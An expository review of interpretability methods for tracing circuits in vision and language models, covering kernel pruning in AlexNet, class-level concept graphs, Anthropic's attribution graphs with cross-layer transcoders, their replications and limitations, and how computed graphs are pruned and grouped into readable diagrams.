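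Hamblin and colleagues draw a close approximation of one AlexNet channel, conv3:56, using only 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading up to it. Each edge in the diagram represents a kernel, with its width set by the kernel's importance score and its colour by the average sign of the kernel's weights. The channel's feature visualisation looks elaborate, but the thickest edges suggest that the channel mainly responds to a magenta dot at the middle right of its window. The node labels come from running feature visualisation on the pruned circuit, so they match the computation in the diagram but may differ from what the same units respond to in the full network.

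Correlation is a lenient measure of how well a circuit preserves the original output. A circuit whose output is always a tenth of the original has a perfect correlation. Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value, so a circuit that reverses the sign of the original output also gets a perfect score. Later layers would react quite differently to either output than to the original. Hamblin and colleagues also measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images they had used to score the kernels.

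Since the scores depend on the images, the method can also isolate the part of a circuit that handles one kind of image. The AlexNet channel conv5:9 responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned one subcircuit to preserve the response to terriers and another to preserve the response to cylinders. As they removed kernels, each subcircuit lost the other category's activations well before its own. The two seemed to share their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, they mixed the images, split them at random and pruned again. The two new subcircuits overlapped heavily, so the separation came from the categories, not just from using two sets of images.

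Hamblin and colleagues argue that if terriers and cylinders excited the channel through some hidden common property, the two responses should have been impossible to separate. Their results for another channel weaken this argument. They pruned a circle detector separately for arcs at different angles and got subcircuits that shared less than a tenth of their kernels, so even a feature with a single meaning, such as "circle", can have separable subcircuits. A similar test on the cat-and-car neuron could not settle whether it detects pointed shapes.

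### What a line means in four larger diagrams

A circuit for one channel does not show how a network combines many features to classify an image. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws an "attribution graph" of the channels that InceptionV1 uses across all the photographs of one class, though the term now usually refers to a graph for a single prompt. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) also works class by class, but its nodes are groups of similar image regions. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a single image and draws a separate circuit for each concept in it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

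| Source | A node is | An edge measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hohman and colleagues | A channel | In how many images of the class the earlier channel is among the five strongest inputs to the later one |
| Kowal and colleagues | A cluster of similar image segments in one layer | How often a small step towards the earlier concept brings activations closer to the later one |
| Kwon and colleagues | A channel, or a hidden dimension in a transformer | How much the later neuron's activation falls when the earlier neuron is set to zero |
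| Żukowska and colleagues | An attention head or MLP layer | Whether the class score suffers when the connection loses information about the object |

To build their graphs, Hohman and colleagues record the most active channels in each layer for each photograph, and for each channel the five inputs that contribute the highest values. They count how often these appear across all the photographs in a class, then select the channels to draw using PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by their links.

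The graph for tench, a yellow-brown fish, contained detectors for fingers, hands and people from the first layers on, but none for fish or scales until a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people rarely hold. Its graph had no detectors for people, only for textures such as stripes and quills, which led to a channel for orange fish in water.

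A channel can have a high count even if the classification does not depend on it. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the frame of the picture, and had to exclude them and recompute every graph. The method also records five inputs for every channel, however weak the fifth is, and it misses inhibition because it selects only the highest contributions.

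Kowal and colleagues measure sensitivity instead. They cut 50 images of a class into segments according to the network's activations, and cluster similar segments in each layer into concepts. For each earlier concept, they train a linear classifier to distinguish its segments from random images, which yields a direction in activation space. An edge weight of 0.9 means that a small step in this direction moves the activations of 90% of the later concept's segments closer to that concept. The weight doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny but consistent effect gets a darker line than a large effect in half of the segments.

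Kowal and colleagues drew graphs with every layer for three networks, averaging over ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through each network, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. The branching factor, a measure of how widely concepts connect between layers, ranged from 5 to 15 before it also fell to about two. These numbers partly reflect the clustering method, which starts with many clusters and discards noisy ones. In graphs with four layers, the edges into the final layer varied more in strength for transformers than for convolutional networks. Kowal and colleagues suggest this difference may help explain the transformers' better accuracy.

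Pushing activations away from a discovered concept reduced accuracy faster than pushing them in a random direction, which is some causal evidence for the nodes. The graphs' explanations of individual errors are more tentative. When a ResNet50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, the tricycle's wheels and handlebar matched concepts from the tricycle graph, while the collapsible hood and the background matched concepts from the rickshaw graph. Kowal and colleagues say only that this may have caused the mistake.

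Kwon and colleagues studied an error of this kind, in which a ResNet50 classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a football. The score for the correct breed rose when they set the neurons of a football-related circuit to zero, and also when they doubled the activations of a circuit related to the dog.

To find circuits, the method starts from neurons whose activation on a given image is among the top 1% of their activations across a dataset. It follows a connection only if the later neuron depends strongly on the earlier one and the images that most excite the two neurons overlap more than average. It found 11 circuits for a photograph of a window screen and 17 for one of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

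In a survey of 33 people, 70% agreed that these circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of Kowal and colleagues. The overlap test makes that result more likely, because it removes strong connections between neurons whose top images differ. It may therefore remove the connections that turn one kind of feature into another, leaving a diagram in which, for example, every node shows the same shade of blue.

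Over 100 images, setting the neurons in the circuits to zero lowered ResNet50's average output score from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of neurons lowered it only to 15.7 when they were chosen at random, and to 16.1 when they were chosen from outside the circuits. The difference was much smaller in MobileNetV3, where the score fell from 17.3 to 13.0 without the circuits and to 15.0 without random neurons. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since the search for circuits begins with neurons that are unusually active on the image. The result shows only that the score depends on these neurons, although Kwon and colleagues call it evidence of faithfulness. Showing that a circuit accounts for the behaviour would require running it with the rest of the network ablated.

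To find a circuit, Żukowska and colleagues pair each photograph with a copy in which software has painted over the object with plausible background. They run the network on the copy, except that connections in the candidate circuit carry the activations from the original photograph. They switch these connections to the copy's activations one by one and drop those that barely affect the class score. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the remaining circuits classified almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method, which estimates importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy.

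Circuits for related classes shared more connections. The circuits for two corgi breeds overlapped far more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles. Repeated searches for the same class gave somewhat different circuits.

Żukowska and colleagues applied the method to a weakness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing a misleading word across a picture can make CLIP identify the picture as the word instead of the object. They found a circuit for this effect and subtracted the direction associated with the added text from the outputs of the circuit's components. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the picture like a frame, accuracy fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same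 size did not show the same pattern, so the circuit's components seem to carry the misleading signal. The experiment does not test every connection in the circuit diagram, because it changes components' outputs instead of deleting connections one at a time.

These circuits are not labelled with pictures. A line from an attention head to an MLP layer shows that the two are connected, but what information passes between them remains unknown. The painted copies also limit what a circuit can contain. Żukowska and colleagues explain that background in both versions produces no difference in activations, so the search drops the connections that carry it. If the software removes a tench but leaves the hands holding it, the circuit could reproduce the classification well and still omit the hands that Hohman and colleagues found by counting.

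## Attribution graphs of language models

The nodes in an attribution graph are much smaller than the attention heads and MLP layers in the circuits of Żukowska and colleagues. Most nodes are single features active on one prompt, with labels such as "the word Digital", and each arrow has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a more readable substitute for a model's MLP layers, then trace how the substitute arrives at one output. The graph is accurate about the original model only if the substitute works in the same way.

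### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

The substitute is a transcoder, whose features each have an encoder vector and one or more decoder vectors. For each feature, the transcoder computes the dot product of the encoder vector and the residual stream. If this pre-activation exceeds the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. The transcoder then multiplies each active feature's decoder vector by its activation and adds up the results to estimate the output of the MLP layer.

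A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. The estimate for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_(k→ℓ) · a_k

Here a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) holds their decoders for layer ℓ. Training minimises

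Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_(ℓ,i)‖ · a_(ℓ,i))

The first term measures how far the estimates are from the real MLP outputs y_ℓ. The second penalises active features. Here d_(ℓ,i) is all the decoders of feature i at layer ℓ, joined into one vector. Since tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. If the formula left out the decoder length, the transcoder could lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

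Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

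The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers and leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on short texts whose next token the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of these texts. Small errors add up because every layer after the first receives input that earlier errors have distorted.

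The substitute disagrees with the original model half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining particular outputs. The graphs instead use a corrected version, the local replacement model, which is built separately for each prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each position, the divisors that normalise the residual stream before each layer, and the gap between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They then freeze the attention patterns and divisors at the recorded values and add the gaps back as error terms.

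The local replacement model reproduces every output of the original exactly on that prompt. This match holds by construction, even with a badly trained transcoder and huge error terms. It doesn't establish that the two models would respond the same way if someone changed the prompt or suppressed a feature.

### Four kinds of node and one kind of edge

An attribution graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. A feature active at two token positions gets two nodes. The value of an output node is its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

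For an edge from a feature s to a node t, the weight is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is a virtual weight. The virtual weight is the amount that one unit of s adds to the pre-activation of t, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Edges from tokens and error terms work in the same way, except that there is no activation to multiply by. Error terms have no incoming edges.

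The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation. The residual stream is a sum of everything that tokens, features and error terms have written to it, and a frozen attention head only copies fixed proportions of that sum from one position to another. Multiplying a sum by the encoder gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up, so

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 has three inputs: a feature with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, a feature with activation 3 and virtual weight −0.2, and an error term contributing 0.3. Its pre-activation is 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.7. The edges account for all of this activation, but 0.3 of it comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

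An edge weight can differ from the effect of removing its source. Without the first input, the pre-activation in this example would be −0.3, so the activation would fall from 1.7 to 0. This drop of 1.7 is smaller than the edge weight of 2.

Edge weights are less arbitrary than the weights in a ReLU network. Doubling a source feature's activation and halving its decoders leaves the edge unchanged. But doubling a target feature's encoder and threshold doubles all its incoming edges, so a reader can compare the thickness of two arrows only when they point into the same feature.

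Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The diagrams people usually see are drawn after software has pruned this graph and researchers have merged features with similar roles into supernodes.

### An acronym, traced from its words

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word excite features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These excite "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features respond to tokens inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one.

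Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues put the three features in one box. The grouping is convenient here, but the features could play different roles on another prompt.

To test the graph, they went back to the original model and set the features in one box to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing each word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. Suppressing "say _A" had little effect on the output until the suppression was five times as strong, perhaps partly because that box contains a single feature.

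The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out because it freezes the attention patterns.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Features are much easier to label for addition, because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plot the results on a square, with one number on each axis and colour showing the feature's activation. A feature for sums near a certain value appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a certain last digit appears as a regular grid.

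For 36 + 59, the graph shows several calculations running in parallel. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, written "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths combine approximate values, such as "about 30" and "about 59", into an estimate near 92. The model combines the last digit with this estimate to get 95.

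The pair feature may look like an unnecessary step, but a simple argument shows why there has to be something like it. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second: p(a) + q(b). Suppose a feature that reads the numbers directly responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

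it must also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No single step can therefore produce a feature for "the sum is 5". Features for particular pairs of inputs can do it in two.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98. The path for the last digit had changed, while the path for the size was mostly intact. The sum 9 + 9 also ends in 8, as if the model had counted the remaining digit twice. But when they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, whereas counting the 6 twice would give 92. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the size of the answer, but not a particular rule for what the model does when one digit is missing.

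The plots also revealed labelling mistakes. From ordinary text examples, the researchers had thought the "_6 + _9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. Its plot shows the difference, since an "ends in 5" feature would also respond to 7 + 8. Most features in language have no such complete plot, so similar mistakes about them could easily go unnoticed.

### Why a shorter path may be the wrong one

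The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps in the graph of a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph of per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph includes a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at the first layer.

Chains like this are common because, in many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and old information fades unless later layers amplify it. A cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain because it has a decoder for every later layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break a path through it.

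The shortcut can also misrepresent the mechanism. Suppose layer 10 of the model strengthens the Copenhagen signal only because layers 2 to 9 have preserved it. A cross-layer transcoder may attribute the contribution at layer 10 directly to a feature at layer 1. Interfering with the signal at layer 5 would then change that contribution in the model but not in the transcoder. This may be happening with the actual Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features excite a Denmark feature, and the two groups then keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is wrong if the original model works that way.

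### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph shows how features interacted on a single prompt. To find how they interact in general, Ameisen and colleagues compute global weights, which don't depend on the prompt. They drop the routes through attention, because attention patterns change with each prompt, and keep only the direct route through the residual stream. The global virtual weight V from feature i to feature j is the product of j's encoder with the sum of i's decoders for the layers in between.

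Most of these weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. The connection between such a pair has no effect in practice, however large its weight. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game had no apparent relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant share of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

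To correct for this, the researchers multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = V_ij · E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

E is the average over a large body of text. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source has an activation of 20 whenever the target is active. After the correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

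Ameisen and colleagues found in their data that the correction moves some tiny weights to the top of the ranking almost entirely because the features occur together, as with the second of these made-up weights. The correction also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is 0 even though the connection matters.

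Studying a narrow task can also reduce interference. Among features active on addition problems, most global connections were interpretable. For instance, features for answers ending in 5 received input from the pairs 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for computing attribution graphs, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode on what several groups had found with the method. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

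The groups reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so it shows both a two-step inference and a memorised association. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. The features also responded to narrower sets of years than an earlier analysis by other methods had suggested. The report attributes this to how transcoders are trained, which favours sparse features.

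The report supports Ameisen and colleagues' choice of transcoder. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

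### Four gaps, and what later work does about them

Attribution graphs don't explain why a model attends to particular earlier words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is probably that "Aunt" came before it. The omission is worse on multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but leaves out how the model identified the right option.

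*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) builds a sparse substitute for attention by replacing a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. Some are cleaner versions of known types, including induction heads, which perform the look-back in the "Aunt Sally" example. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, combined these heads with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models.

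*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles mark attention nodes, and circles mark transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows the features that made the head attend from one position to another. Some of these come in pairs, because an attention score is a product of a query at one position and a key at the other. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the useful pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The new graphs can therefore represent a step that the original method had to omit, although the sparse heads are another approximation whose accuracy needs checking.

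Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, there is evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. In a simplified version, the ten digits sit around a circle, and adding 3 is the same rotation from any digit. A transcoder trained to use few features at a time may instead learn a separate feature for each pair of digits, up to a hundred features. It could then give the right answer for every pair without representing the rotation.

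The "_6 + _9" feature may be a fragment of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues see the trigonometric account as partly compatible with their own and allow that their features may not be the simplest description. They also point out that periodic waves do not describe some important features well, such as one for answers beginning with 95. The dispute is hard to settle with attribution graphs alone, because building them from these features already biases them towards one of the two descriptions.

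An attribution graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers, not how it adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. They suggest merging graphs from many prompts, but this can be difficult because features can be too specific. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them. To merge such graphs, a researcher would first have to decide which features count as the same.

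A trace of active features also omits whatever the model has suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that turn off when it recognises a name. Explaining why it makes up an answer requires knowing what suppressed these features, but inactive features have no nodes in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works only if the researcher already has a hypothesis.

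Since error terms have no incoming edges, tracing stops wherever one of them supplies most of a feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku refuses a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that many graphs contained too many error terms to trace the important circuits. They trained the replacement model further to bring its predictions closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that the graphs could trace back to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

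### Tracing with the model's own neurons

Tracing the original model's MLP neurons directly, without a substitute, avoids reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues used such a method, RelP, to find their subject-verb circuits of roughly 200 neurons. RelP runs the model forwards as usual, but when computing gradients it treats attention patterns, normalisation divisors and the curved part of each neuron's response as constants, much as the local replacement model does. A neuron's score on a prompt is its activation times the gradient of the output. If a contrasting prompt is available, such as the same sentence with a singular subject, the score uses the change in activation instead.

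This requires no extra training and only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues also repeated the test of cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations. Two quite different kinds of node lead to the same account of the intermediate step, so that account is less likely to be an artefact of transcoders.

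Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on every measure they used. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain part of the disagreement. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically about 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this reproduced the model badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had reported. When they trained a single linear map to correct each layer's output, the predictions came closer to the original model's than those of transcoders did, although the MLP outputs remained less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

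Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the Gemma 3 models they tested, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers but were rare in early ones. A late-layer feature in an attribution graph may therefore often be nearly equivalent to a single neuron.

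Transcoders still have advantages. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret at ordinary activation levels. All the neurons in a layer together give its exact output, but if a graph keeps only 50 of them, the rest count as error. With that many nodes, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the graph unexplained than neurons did, but another type of transcoder did not.

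### Graphs for models that see or draw

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. An image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which the graph represents in the same way as words. Labelling the features is harder, because a highlighted image token does not reveal which part of the picture it represents. Yang and colleagues use maps of the encoder's attention to locate that part, but the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Computing a graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one H100. Collecting the examples needed to label about 1,000 features takes 20 hours.

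In one experiment, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the Mars features and switched on Earth features from another graph. The answer changed to Earth. They ran this test on a version of Gemma whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders, so the result supports the graph as a description of that replacement model, and only indirectly as a description of Gemma itself. The same caution applies to their explanation of why the model counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand. In the graph, strong features for "hand" activate "five", while visual features for "6" stay weak.

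Image generators need a larger change because they apply the same network over several steps to turn noise into a picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces FLUX.1 [schnell], which takes four steps and keeps text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Its transcoders receive the current step as an extra input. An image has no single output token to explain, so each graph ends at a feature, such as one for cat eyes, at one position and one step.

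Across 20 prompts, the text stream's share of attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" confirmed the shift. It removed the cat from 72.2% of images when applied during the first two steps and from none when applied during the last two.

Mazur and colleagues also checked whether a graph helps choose which features to change. FLUX often generates a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. They suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose either from the image feature's attribution graph or by simpler rules. A person judged the results for eight prompts without knowing which method had produced each image.

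| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the main benefit of using the graph was that fewer objects were damaged. The graph helped even though such graphs are far from complete. On average, features in the image stream received only 46% of their input from other features and 30% from error terms.

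## Reducing a computed circuit to a readable diagram

A paper's diagram of an attribution graph usually has about ten boxes. Pruning, grouping and the choice of which boxes to show can each make the diagram no longer match the computed graph, even if the graph describes the model correctly.

### Ranking nodes by influence

A node's direct edge to the output is a poor guide to its importance, because an early feature may act only through later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count every route from a node to the output. They put the edge weights into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. They then take absolute values and divide each row by its sum, so that the weights into each node add up to 1. Unlike the raw weights, these shares don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the target feature.

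The strength of a route is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A contains the routes of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The shorter form works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards, so no route can visit a node twice. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several output tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

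Take a graph with one token, one feature, one output, two error terms and four edges:

| Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|
| Token → feature | 0.75 |
| First error term → feature | 0.25 |
| Feature → output | 0.8 |
| Second error term → output | 0.2 |

The feature has an influence of 0.8. The token has no direct edge to the output, but its influence is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first error term has an influence of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the second also has 0.2. A ranking by direct edges would put the token last, although most of the output traces back to it.

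To test the ranking, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the output. The feature's activation was the worst predictor.

Taking absolute values hides whether an edge excites or inhibits its target. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower the logit of "football". Both edges increase the features' influence. Influence can also be high when the net effect is zero. A feature that raises the output by 5 through one route and lowers it by 5 through another ranks as high as one that raises it by 5 through both.

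Ameisen and colleagues mention setting all negative weights to zero as an alternative. That would remove inhibition from the ranking, so a node that only suppresses a rival answer would look useless. With either choice, the diagram needs to show the original signs, for example with two colours of arrow.

### Two scores for what a graph leaves unexplained

A node's influence can be interpreted as the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. The walk always ends at a token or an error term, because neither has any inputs.

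The replacement score is the chance that the walk ends at a token. In the four-edge example, it is 0.6, the token's influence. With several tokens, it is the sum of their influences.

The completeness score concerns single steps instead of whole walks. For each node with inputs, it takes the share that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence. The output counts with a weight of 1. In the example, features and tokens supply 0.8 of the output's input and 0.75 of the feature's, so the score is

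(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78

A route that starts at an error term adds nothing to the replacement score, even if every later step runs through well-understood features, but those later steps do count towards completeness. The gap between the two scores therefore grows as routes get longer. For example, if features and tokens supply 80% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8 whatever the route length, while the replacement score is 0.64 if all routes have two steps and 0.41 if they have four.

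Ameisen and colleagues published graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph of per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, but a much smaller part of the per-layer graph traces back to the prompt, so completeness alone is not enough to compare the graphs. Per-layer graphs also tend to have longer paths.

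### How much pruning costs

To prune the graph, the software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then recalculates influence in the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the top-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

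Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss by recalculating completeness, counting the deleted nodes as error. They published results for four thresholds on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

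Removing the first nodes lowers completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, but going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The table covers one short prompt, so the right threshold could differ elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues call their defaults arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

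Here, a threshold of 0.8 gives a completeness of 0.70, so the threshold also doesn't measure how much the graph explains. Readers need the caption to give the completeness as well as the threshold.

For long prompts, the software may never compute the full graph. It can start at the output, find the inputs of the most influential nodes, and continue from there until it reaches a set number of nodes. Nodes it has not yet explored count as error. A feature may be missing from such a graph because it had little influence, or because the search stopped before reaching the part of the graph where it matters.

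### Merging features by hand

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then merge nodes into supernodes, such as the box for the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph. They may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar output tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show.

Ameisen and colleagues try to group features only if they excite one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried to automate this by clustering features according to their decoders or edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

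A feature can belong in a box even if the label describes only part of what it responds to. The "Michael Jordan" box in the basketball graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The label is reasonable on this prompt, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the feature's general meaning.

Merging nodes also means merging their edges. To get the weight of an arrow between two boxes, Ameisen and colleagues average the input that the target's members receive from the source. Members count for more if more of their input comes from outside their own box. Suppose one member gets all its input from outside, including 0.6 from the source, and another gets only 0.25 from outside, including 0.05 from the source. The weight is

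(1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.49

A plain average would give 0.33. The weighting makes sense if the second member mostly repeats a signal from the first, because its few outside connections are then a poor guide to where the box gets its information.

Grouping features into a box can also create a path that does not exist in the graph. Suppose a token excites feature a, and feature b raises the output, but a affects neither b nor the output. If a and b share a box, the diagram shows an arrow from the token to the box and another from the box to the output. This looks like a path from the token to the output, but no signal can travel along it. Grouping only features that excite one another makes this less likely.

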